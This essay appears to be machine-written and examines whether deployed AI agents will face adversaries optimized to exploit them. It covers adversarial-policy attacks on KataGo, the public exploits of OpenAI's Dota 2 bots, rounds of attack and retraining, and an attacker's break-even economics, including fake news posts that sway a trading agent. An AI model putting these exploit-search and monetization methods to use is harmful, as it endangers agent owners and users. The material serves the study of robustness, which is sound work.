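# Whether deployed AI agents will face adversaries optimized to exploit them

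## What the attack on Go programs required

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps on somebody's behalf, for example by browsing websites, buying goods, placing trades, or writing and running code. Any such program has weaknesses, meaning that some sequence of inputs would make it act badly. A weakness harms the agent's owner only if somebody finds and exploits it. Most of the people and programs that an agent deals with aren't looking for weaknesses, but a criminal, a commercial rival or another company's agent might be. With enough attempts on the agent or a copy of it, they might find a flaw that years of ordinary use hadn't revealed.

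The clearest example of such a search comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their programs won nearly every game against it, although they play Go at about the level of a beginner. The researchers also recorded how many games, how much computing time and what access to KataGo the attack required, so we can compare these requirements with what someone attacking a shopping or trading agent would have.

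### Exploitability and the best response

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to fix the terms. Take a player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. An opponent who always shows paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always showing rock would average 0 against this player, and always showing scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against one particular fixed opponent. The fair value of the game, which each side gets when both play perfectly, is zero. Exploitability is how much more than the fair value the best response can win, here 0.25 per round. For a fixed strategy *s* in a game whose value to the opponent is *v*:

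exploitability(*s*) = (the most any opponent can earn on average against *s*) − *v*

A player who mixes the three throws evenly has an exploitability of zero. The rock-heavy player breaks even against such an opponent, so a tournament against even mixers would not reveal the weakness, however long it ran. An opponent who wants the extra 0.25 must first notice the habit. In 100 rounds, the rock-heavy player throws rock about 50 times and an even mixer about 33 times, and chance moves these counts by only five or so. A hundred rounds are usually enough to notice the habit, provided the player keeps it.

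Always showing paper is a bad strategy in general. It loses every round to an opponent who always shows scissors, even though that opponent loses 0.25 a round to the rock-heavy player. An adversarial policy is a strategy like this, trained to beat one particular target and possibly weak against everyone else. The term comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which studied simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker, which had less than 3% as much training as the runner, won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted posture, and seeing this caused the runner's neural network to choose bad movements. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games.

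In small games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear programming to find how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, then averages those gains over the players. The paper warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. Researchers have done the exact calculation for one form of two-player poker with roughly 10^14 decision points, but Go has about 10^170 positions, which is too many.

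Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced the exact opponent with a learned one. If the target's strategy stays fixed, its replies are part of the environment, and standard reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can look for the strategy that earns the most against it. The learner's winnings are a lower bound on the target's true exploitability, since a better attacker may exist, so a failed search is weak evidence that the target is sound. The bound can be far below the true value. Against the poker program Slumbot, their general method won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand, while an older method, built for poker and tuned by hand, had won 4,020 against a slightly different version of the program.

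A program's strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to how well a determined opponent could do against it. Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, at Go. The version that won about 77% of their games against each other was easier to exploit: a learned adversary beat it in roughly 40% of games and the weaker version in roughly 20%. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar split in a card game, Legends of Code and Magic, where closely matched agents scored 28 points apart against a learner seeking a best response, though on a single training run for each.

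### How the attack on KataGo worked

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For a given position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. A visit, the unit of search, is roughly one position examined. Using the network alone, KataGo is about as good as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

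KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attackers made a few changes to this method. Their adversary program started as a small network with random values and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. They included only the adversary's own moves in its training data, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

The researchers also changed how the adversary searched for moves. A program trained by self-play normally searches as if its opponent would reply the way it would itself. That would hide the most useful lines of play, which work only because this particular opponent makes mistakes. So wherever it was KataGo's turn in the search tree, the adversary used the reply given by KataGo's network. This requires gray-box access, which means being able to run the target on any input and see its outputs, but not its weights, the learned numbers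 inside the network. This method left out KataGo's own search. A more faithful version ran that search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplied the compute required by KataGo's search budget, and the simpler version was mostly good enough.

An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo's strongest network and have little to learn from, so the researchers used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training. The adversary started against an early, weak one and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually raised the amount of search KataGo could use to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary was trained with KataGo's code, which also trains a network to predict side facts such as who will own each point of the board, so it could learn something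 even from defeats.

### Two exploits and their results

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo had far more territory by human reckoning. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and under the scoring rules KataGo got no points for areas that still held enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 135 points on average, but it passed and lost in 247 of them. Some observers objected that KataGo was only following human custom, by which players agree to remove hopeless stones before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on and was configured to use.

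Finding the passing trick took only 20.4 days on a single V100 (an Nvidia data-center processor), or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The trick was also easy to counter. With eight visits of search per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, and a hand-written rule against premature passing stopped the trick altogether.

The researchers then repeated the procedure against KataGo with that rule in place, and the second adversary found a more serious weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that end up joined in a ring. The adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. A person with a few months' experience could see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move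 before. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the free points next to a ring several times, as if going around it repeatedly, and so greatly overestimates the ring's safety.

Wang and colleagues measured both adversaries against KataGo's strongest network, without the rule on passing:

| Adversary | KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|
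| Passing trick | none | 99.9% | 1,048 |
| Cyclic attack | none | 100% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic attack | 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Cyclic attack | 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| Cyclic attack | 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows are based on few games, so chance alone could move the 72% by about twelve points either way. They still rule out more search as a practical defense, since ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the cyclic adversary took just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits.

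Both adversaries play Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both. According to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, the novice won two games against the passing adversary by over 250 points each. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human professional, a circle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. These results are the evidence that the researchers found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than training a stronger player with less compute.

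The attack on KataGo transferred to a limited extent, meaning that it sometimes worked against systems the attacker never trained on. The cyclic adversary, unchanged, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program. Small differences between systems could make an attack much less effective. Late in its training, the passing adversary won nearly every game against KataGo's newest network but only about 22% against an older one.

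A human was much better at using the attack against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server, a KataGo variant that the team had no part in. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. The team's search against one open program had exposed a flaw common to much of the field. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on programs including FineArt and Sai, and *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, also lists Golaxy.

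### Six conditions

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, but they acknowledge that Go programs may instead be unusually fragile. Either way, six features of their situation made the attack easier, and someone attacking a deployed agent may lack any of them.

1. The attacker gains from the target's loss. In Go one side's win is the other's defeat, so training to win and training to do harm are the same thing. Most trade leaves both sides better off, and an attacker there needs some way to turn the agent's mistake into money. Economists' standard example is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with inconsistent preferences, that leaves it with less than it began with.

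2. The attacker has access to the target or a close copy. Anyone can download KataGo and query it in private, without its owner's knowledge. The attackers also had its whole training history, which supplied the weaker opponents for the curriculum. Timbers and colleagues remark that where access is limited, it may be unrealistic for adversaries to probe an agent at all, and that its developers could then attend more to ordinary performance.

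3. Feedback is clear. Every game ended with a score that a computer could read off at once. A fraudster whose message gets no answer does not learn whether a filter caught it, the agent ignored it or nobody read it.

4. The budget of tries is large. The cyclic adversary played about a million training games and the passing adversary about 92,000, and a lost game cost only computing time. No one could suspend the adversary's account after the first thousand odd-looking games.

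5. The target stays fixed. KataGo's copy did not change while the adversary studied it. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption as realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it. A target that changes does not necessarily escape: Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that none of the three defenses they tested on Go programs withstood freshly trained adversaries. But each change obliges the attacker to search again, and to pay for it.

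6. Legal moves suffice for the exploit. The adversary only placed stones and passed, like any player. It did not tamper with KataGo's code or falsify what KataGo saw of the board. An attacker on a browsing agent would be as well placed if ordinary web text could do the damage, as it does in prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in content the agent reads.

The experiments show that the six conditions together are enough. They are weaker evidence about which ones an attacker could do without, because Wang and colleagues kept most of them in place throughout. The exception is access to the target. Pelrine won almost every game against the program on the server without ever querying its network, and with few games in which to learn its habits. The private search had already been run on a related program. A search can also take far fewer than a million games, since the passing trick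 took less than a tenth as many. The number needed depends on how deep the flaw lies, which nobody knows beforehand.

### Accident, opportunism and optimization

A deployed agent can face three degrees of pressure. The mildest is accidental, when a weakness surfaces in ordinary use without anyone looking for it. The next is an opportunistic attacker, who reuses known or simple tricks without searching for weaknesses in the particular target. The most severe is an optimized adversary, who searches systematically for the target's weaknesses using feedback from the target or a close copy.

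Experiments show that the gap between these levels can be large. Gleave and colleagues pitted their targets against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, behavior as unfamiliar to the targets from training as the adversary's contortions. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in sumo wrestling, so unfamiliar behavior alone rarely defeated the targets there. In a penalty shootout they won 30 to 50% of the time, which shows that some targets fail even against opponents that aren't trained to exploit them.

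Wang and colleagues wrote several crude attacks by hand. The best of them, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as white against KataGo without search. None of the crude attacks worked well once KataGo had four visits per move, whereas the cyclic adversary was still winning at ten million visits per move.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 as a sparring partner and for analysis, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they later found. Rings of stones are rare in normal play, so for about three years the flaw involving them did KataGo's users almost no harm. Then the researchers ran a search, which took about 2,200 processor-days for the cyclic attack, and published what they found. The players who later beat other programs with rings of stones ran no search of their own. They needed the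 idea, enough skill to carry it out and a target with the same flaw. An agent too obscure to attract an optimized adversary can therefore still lose to an attack that someone found by searching against a different agent.

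## Game agents opened to the public and repeatedly patched

The team that beat KataGo had a private copy of the program and thousands of processor-days to search it for flaws. Most people who want to beat a program have neither, but they can play it, watch what happens and compare notes. OpenAI twice let the public do this with programs that had just defeated leading professionals at the video game Dota 2. Amateurs learned to beat one of them within a day, but teams won under 1% of their games against the other. KataGo's developer has trained the program against the attack, and researchers have measured how well the retrained program withstands a new search for flaws.

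### The one-on-one bot

In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, and each team also gets a steady stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, which march past the enemy's defensive towers toward its base. The full game is five against five, but some tournaments include one-on-one matches. In August 2017, OpenAI brought a one-on-one bot that had learned mostly by playing against itself to The International, the game's world championship.

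OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0, and a day later beat Sumail, the best one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. Earlier that week, another professional, Pajkatt, had won one of three games against an older version by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. Pajkatt lured the bot into fights and then healed. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never practiced against an early wand. OpenAI added that purchase to its training games.

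Visitors to the championship then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it by any means they could. There was a prize, an in-game item for the hero that the bot played. Dot Esports reported that all 50 prizes had gone by the end of the day, to people who weren't professionals. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three kinds:

- Players attracted the bot's creeps just as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map. The bot's tower, left without support, eventually fell. According to a winner whom htxt (2017) quoted, taking the first tower was the usual route to victory.
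- Players bought two items that made their hero faster than the bot at the start, got a quick kill, and used the head start to get the second kill they needed.
- Several strong players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five area attacks in quick succession. This took a lot of skill.

Arteezy played ten games and Sumail nine, and both professionals seem to have been testing whether they could outplay the bot. The visitors had a hundred times as many tries between them and no reason to play normally. Leading creeps around the map is useless as a general Dota strategy, much as the cyclic adversary's moves are useless as a general Go strategy, but it worked because the bot had never met it in self-play. OpenAI expected to fix these exploits as it had fixed the early wand, by adding each one to the training games.

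### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI's next program, OpenAI Five, played the five-a-side game with only 17 of the 117 heroes. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) then announced that anyone could play it from April 18 to 21. The company knew that its one-on-one bot had been exploitable, and it wanted to learn how exploitable the new program was.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. People abandoned 3,140 of the games, some before play had properly begun, and OpenAI counted these as wins, which slightly inflates the percentage. Without them, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

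Players spent an average of two and a half hours trying to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, and one spent nearly 30, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. It took 459 games, a little over six hours, for anyone to win. ONE Esports reported that the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. By then players were trading suspected weaknesses on Reddit and Discord.

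Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team had ten of the 42 human wins, and that only three other teams won three in a row. ONE Esports describes how the ten-win team played. OpenAI Five was at its best in large group fights, so the team avoided them and attacked along separate lanes. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach their base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to hit buildings and escape. The program was also slow to defend its Ancient, the structure whose loss ends the game, so the players bought items suited to destroying buildings and finished quickly once the Ancient was exposed.

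These tactics worked repeatedly because the agent did not change between matches. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so every team played the same version. A tenth win earned a team a higher place on a leaderboard. Against an agent that holds money, each repetition could pay as much as the last until the owner noticed.

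Most teams barely searched, playing just over two games each on average. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate among teams that won at least once. If that figure pools their games, these teams played about 175 games in total, or six each. Persistence probably helped, but this comparison can't prove it, because teams that play more have more chances of a lucky win, and better players may be more willing to keep playing.

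Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that with the whole internet trying to break the program, nobody had found the easily executed exploits that hand-programmed bots suffer from. He said this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems robust. His claim about exploits fits the evidence, but the evidence gives less support for confidence in future systems than he suggested. The number of games played in the entire Arena was about 8% of the number that KataGo's passing adversary played in training. Those games were divided among thousands of teams, who could share what they learned in forum threads but had no copy of OpenAI Five to practice on in private.

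Within months, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI had trained a second version of OpenAI Five from scratch, using about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the final version of the original. The new version had also learned by self-play and was simply a better player, so its record doesn't reveal a hidden flaw like KataGo's trouble with rings. It does show that an agent that scores 99.4% against people can still lose almost every game to another program. It is still unknown whether OpenAI Five had a weakness that a poor player could exploit reliably, because the Arena had no trained adversary.

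### Training KataGo against the attack

An agent's owner can change it after seeing the same trick repeatedly. The best-documented attempt involves KataGo, whose developer, David Wu, has kept training it by self-play since the cyclic attack became known. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions modeled on the original adversary's play. Online players kept finding other arrangements of rings that the program misjudged, which helped Wu identify weaknesses to train against. He added positions with those arrangements too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

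The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then attacked them again by fine-tuning an existing adversary, continuing its training against the patched program. This was an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker revises it in response to the target's defense. The revised cyclic adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move.

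They also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to build rings, and it found a different weakness. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input. This "gift" adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but it did worse when KataGo searched more.

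In February 2024 Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all of about 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then did another round of fine-tuning, starting from an older cyclic adversary, and got one that builds a bigger, oblong ring. This adversary beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

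The extra training took 293 processor-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. An attacker without an earlier adversary to build on would have needed much more, since training that adversary accounted for over 90% of the attack's total compute.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's priority was a strong Go program, and adversarial positions were a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined defender would do better. They trained the original KataGo network with 18% of its games against the cyclic adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the improved program and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this process for nine rounds.

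Each defended program soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But the defense weakened ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defended program.

A last adversary, trained against that final program, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. But it had trained through all nine rounds, against intermediate versions of the defender that a real attacker would seldom have. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final program. One started from the same early, pre-ring stage as the gift adversary and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of its target's training compute. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits.

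The nine rounds of training were less demanding than they sound. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly against any target using 16 visits or more, and the researchers had to limit its training because of the cost. The defender therefore trained against weak opponents in the rounds that followed. A developer with more money might have produced a program that was harder to beat.

### A different kind of network

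KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points, so information from one side of a large ring has to pass through many layers to reach the other. Wu had suggested that this design caused KataGo to misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

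The original cyclic adversary, unchanged, won 2.5% of games against the new transformer-based program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers now suspect self-play. A program that only faces opponents that play the way it does rarely reaches positions that both sides misjudge. The researchers tested one fairly small transformer and don't rule out that a much deeper one would resist the attack. They also cite a hybrid of the two designs, built by another group in 2024, that was harder to fool with ring positions than a comparable convolutional network but was still vulnerable.

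The results for all three defenses are below. Compute is the total used to train the adversary, including any adversary it started from, as a share of the total used to train the target.

| Target | Adversary | Target's search per move | Games won by the adversary | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 visits | 65% | 13% |
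| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 visits | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, bigger ring | 4,096 visits | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, bigger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Trained through all rounds | 4,096 visits | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Trained through all rounds | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New, from the early stage | 512 visits | 81% | 5% |
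| After nine rounds | New, from the cyclic adversary | 512 visits | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 visits | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% mostly reflects how little training the target had, not the strength of the defense. Fine-tuning the adversary took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the program it beat. The researchers tested KataGo itself only up to its May 2024 network. They did not attack the series of larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month.

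### Why old attacks failed and new ones worked

Once an adversary in training finds a pattern that wins, its training doesn't push it to find others. Against the December 2023 network, the cyclic adversary built nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game, so a defender trained on those games only has to recognize that shape. Over the nine rounds, new adversaries responded by changing the ring's size, its position on the board, or the stones inside it. The group inside the ring was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds, and almost minimal in the last.

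A person would see these as the same trick and answer them all the same way, by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks did not generalize smoothly from one version to the next. Each patch covered the variations in the training data and little beyond them, and there are many ways to arrange stones in and around a ring. OpenAI's fix for the early wand in Dota was similarly narrow. It dealt with the wand, but days later visitors were winning by leading creeps around the map.

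The adversary from the last of the nine rounds beat every earlier version of the defended program, and the adversary with the bigger ring also beat older KataGo networks. An agent that is no longer updated is therefore exposed to attacks developed against its successors.

### Where the attacker's cost rose

The defenses gave some protection, mainly when the target searched a lot. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The two new adversaries that met only the final program of the nine rounds won 4% and 5% at that setting. An owner who ran the program with that much search would have been fairly safe from both. But 512 visits is enough to beat any human, so an owner who judged the program by its ordinary results would see little reason to use eight times as many.

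That protection may also be less secure than it appears from the low win rates. Both adversaries had stopped improving when the researchers ended training, but such stalls don't always last. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The adversary that had trained through all nine rounds won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, so the final program had weaknesses that survive deep search. Finding them took about 7,300 processor-days in total, more than three times as many as the original attack.

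Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defender. This gives Tseng and colleagues some hope. If blocking a known attack takes so little compute, they reason, a defender with a large enough collection of attacks might eventually block them all, and the obstacle is the compute needed to find them. They also suggest defenses that update the target while an attacker is still probing it, which would remove the fixed target that all of these adversaries relied on.

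The ratio helps only a defender who can see the attacks. In the experiment, the defender's side did both the attacking and the defending. Wu got the attacks with little effort because players posted the positions they found and the researchers disclosed their adversaries. A thief would have no reason to share an attack, so the agent's owner would have to reconstruct it from the agent's losses or search for it.

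## When searching for a weakness pays the attacker

The researchers who attacked KataGo used thousands of processor-days and earned no money from beating it. A thief would have to recover the cost of the search. Whether deployed agents will face optimized adversaries therefore depends partly on how much a search costs and how much money an attacker can make from the weakness it finds.

Before AI agents existed, security researchers were already trying to explain why so few people are harmed online each year when most neglect basic precautions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft, offers an economic explanation. An attacker who targets millions of people must profit on average across all of them, and most possible attacks aren't profitable on that scale. For instance, knowing the name of a customer's dog will occasionally get an attacker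 into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

There are also too few criminals for every user to face the attacker security engineers often assume, a determined one who tries everything until something works. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that two billion people were online at the time, so even two million attackers would have been outnumbered a thousand to one. The assumption may still be right for a bank.

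### The profit condition

Herley's condition for an attack that criminals will keep using is short:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the attacker's average gain across all attempts, including failed ones. C is the average cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

Turning access into money is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules," who accept a transfer from a hijacked account and send the money on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, not stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft, and that this is why stolen bank logins reportedly sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. Criminals also paid only $100 to $180 for control of a thousand infected computers in developed countries.

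An attack can still pay at such prices if its cost barely grows with the number of people attacked. Herley calls these attacks scalable. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then for a scalable attack

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

where ≪ means "is much less than." Spam is the usual example, since two million emails cost little more to send than one million. Herley's advice to a criminal with such an attack would be to "attack everyone as often as possible," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

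Most attacks aren't like this. An attacker who gets past a bank's security questions by researching where customers went to school has to repeat the research for each customer, so the effort rises in proportion to N. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another of Herley's papers, argues that such an attacker needs victims worth much more than average and must be able to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to make this possible, but the attacker then ignores nearly everybody else.

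### Finding targets worth attacking

A target is viable if the attack would work and the attacker could get the money out. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calculates when attacking everyone is profitable. If each attempt costs C and a viable target brings a net gain of G, the viable share of the population must exceed C/(G + C). When 1% of people are viable, the net gain must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

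Below that threshold, the attacker has to pick targets by outward signs, such as address or occupation. Let *d* be the share of targets that are viable, and *T* the share of attempts that must succeed for the attack to be profitable. When *d* is small, the signs must be about *T*/*d* times as common among viable targets as among the rest. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable and 1 attempt in 20 must succeed, the signs must be about (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times as common among viable targets.

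In a population of ten million, 1,000 people would be viable. Suppose half of them show the sign, compared with only 0.1% of everyone else, so that it is 500 times as common among viable people. An attacker who targets everybody with the sign will make about 10,500 attempts and succeed 500 times, or roughly once in 21, and will miss the other 500 viable people. Few real signs are this informative. Herley cites figures for screening mammograms, which, even after decades of work to improve them, are positive about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

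When the signs of a viable target are less reliable, attackers have to leave most viable targets alone. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacking the most promising 1% of the population would still lose money, the most profitable strategy reaches only about 5% of viable targets. Attackers also struggle to learn which signs to look for, because they would need to study many past victims. The Nigerian email scam gets around this by having victims select themselves. Most people find the story of West African riches absurd, so the few who reply are unusually gullible, and the scammer spends time only on them.

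### One search, many copies

Florêncio and Herley applied this reasoning to people, not to AI agents. The break-even formula below extends their argument, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

Copies of an agent differ from each other much less than people do, and many customers may use agents built on the same model. An attacker who can run one copy in private can search for an input that makes it misbehave, then try that input on all the others. The attacker no longer needs many victims to learn what works. Most of the effort goes into the initial search, and each further target adds little.

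Let *F* be the cost of the search, *p* the share of attempts that succeed, *v* the money the attacker keeps from each success, and *c* the cost of each attempt. An attempt earns *pv* − *c* on average, so the number of attempts needed to repay the search is

*n* = *F* / (*pv* − *c*)

Suppose the search costs $100,000, 2% of attempts succeed, each success is worth $50, and each attempt costs 10 cents. An attempt then earns 0.02 × $50 − $0.10 = $0.90 on average, and the attacker breaks even after about 111,000 attempts. At 10,000 attempts a day, this takes about 11 days. If the developer fixes the flaw after a week, the attacker has earned back $63,000 and lost $37,000. If the fix takes 30 days, the attacker makes a profit of $170,000.

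The table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Average earnings per attempt | Attempts to break even | Days at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.90 | 111,000 | 11 |
| Search costs $1 million | $0.90 | 1.1 million | 111 |
| Search costs $1,000 | $0.90 | 1,100 | 0.1 |
| 10% of attempts succeed | $4.90 | 20,400 | 2 |
| 1% of attempts succeed | $0.40 | 250,000 | 25 |
| 0.2% of attempts succeed | $0 | never | never |
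| A success is worth $500 | $9.90 | 10,100 | 1 |
| A success is worth $10 | $0.10 | 1 million | 100 |
| An attempt costs 1 cent | $0.99 | 101,000 | 10 |
| An attempt costs 50 cents | $0.50 | 200,000 | 20 |

The time an attacker needs to turn a profit grows in proportion to the cost of the search. A lower success rate or a less valuable success can rule out a profit altogether, because an attacker who loses money on the average attempt can't recover the loss by trying more often. The requirement that *pv* > *c* is Herley's threshold for attacking everyone, in different symbols.

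The formula also assumes that the search succeeds. If only one search in four does, the attacker spends an average of $400,000 per usable exploit and needs 44 days to recover that money. Once the search is over, identical copies of the agent reduce the attacker's risk because they tend to fail in the same way. A few attempts will show whether the exploit works outside the attacker's own tests, and if it doesn't, the attacker can stop before spending much more.

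In some settings, one attempt can reach every copy of an agent at once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested an agent that read the news each day and decided whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. The attacker they imagined could only post in public. Two invented news items of about 30 words changed the agent's decision in every trial on all 15 stocks tested. The researchers wrote both items without searching for wording that worked against the agent. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

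Such an attacker pays for only one post, however many agents read it. In a simulation on past prices, fake good news led each agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. Wang and Saxena estimate very roughly that someone who traded ahead of these orders could gain $10 per agent. If so, a post that moved 10,000 agents would repay a $100,000 search. The $10 estimate comes from a simple model of how orders move prices, and collecting the gain would take capital and a brokerage account, which their attacker doesn't have.

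### Patches, refunds and differences between agents

Making 10,000 attempts a day is hard to hide. Herley notes that attacks on this scale alert defenders, and other criminals, who start competing for the same victims. The attacker in the example could try to stay unnoticed by making only 100 attempts a day, but would then need three years to break even. A richer target requires far fewer attempts. If each success were worth $50,000 and each attempt cost $100, with the same 2% success rate, 111 attempts would repay the search. An agent that visibly controls a lot of money can therefore attract a dedicated search even if no other agent is like it.

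After a developer writes a fix, customers still have to install it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe the number of systems still vulnerable after time *t* as

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−λ*t*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and λ is the rate at which owners install fixes. They cite evidence that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If agents followed that pattern, and the attacker couldn't tell which ones had the fix, the success rate in the example would fall from 2% to 0.2% in about six months. Attempts would then stop paying, but by that time the attacker would have made about $430,000 after paying for the search. A company that hosts an agent for its customers can update all of them on the same day. Customers who run an agent on their own machines will probably be slower.

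The fix also has to withstand new attacks. Getting past KataGo's patches took less than a tenth of the attack's total compute. If the same proportion held here, a second search would cost $10,000, which the attacker would recover in just over a day.

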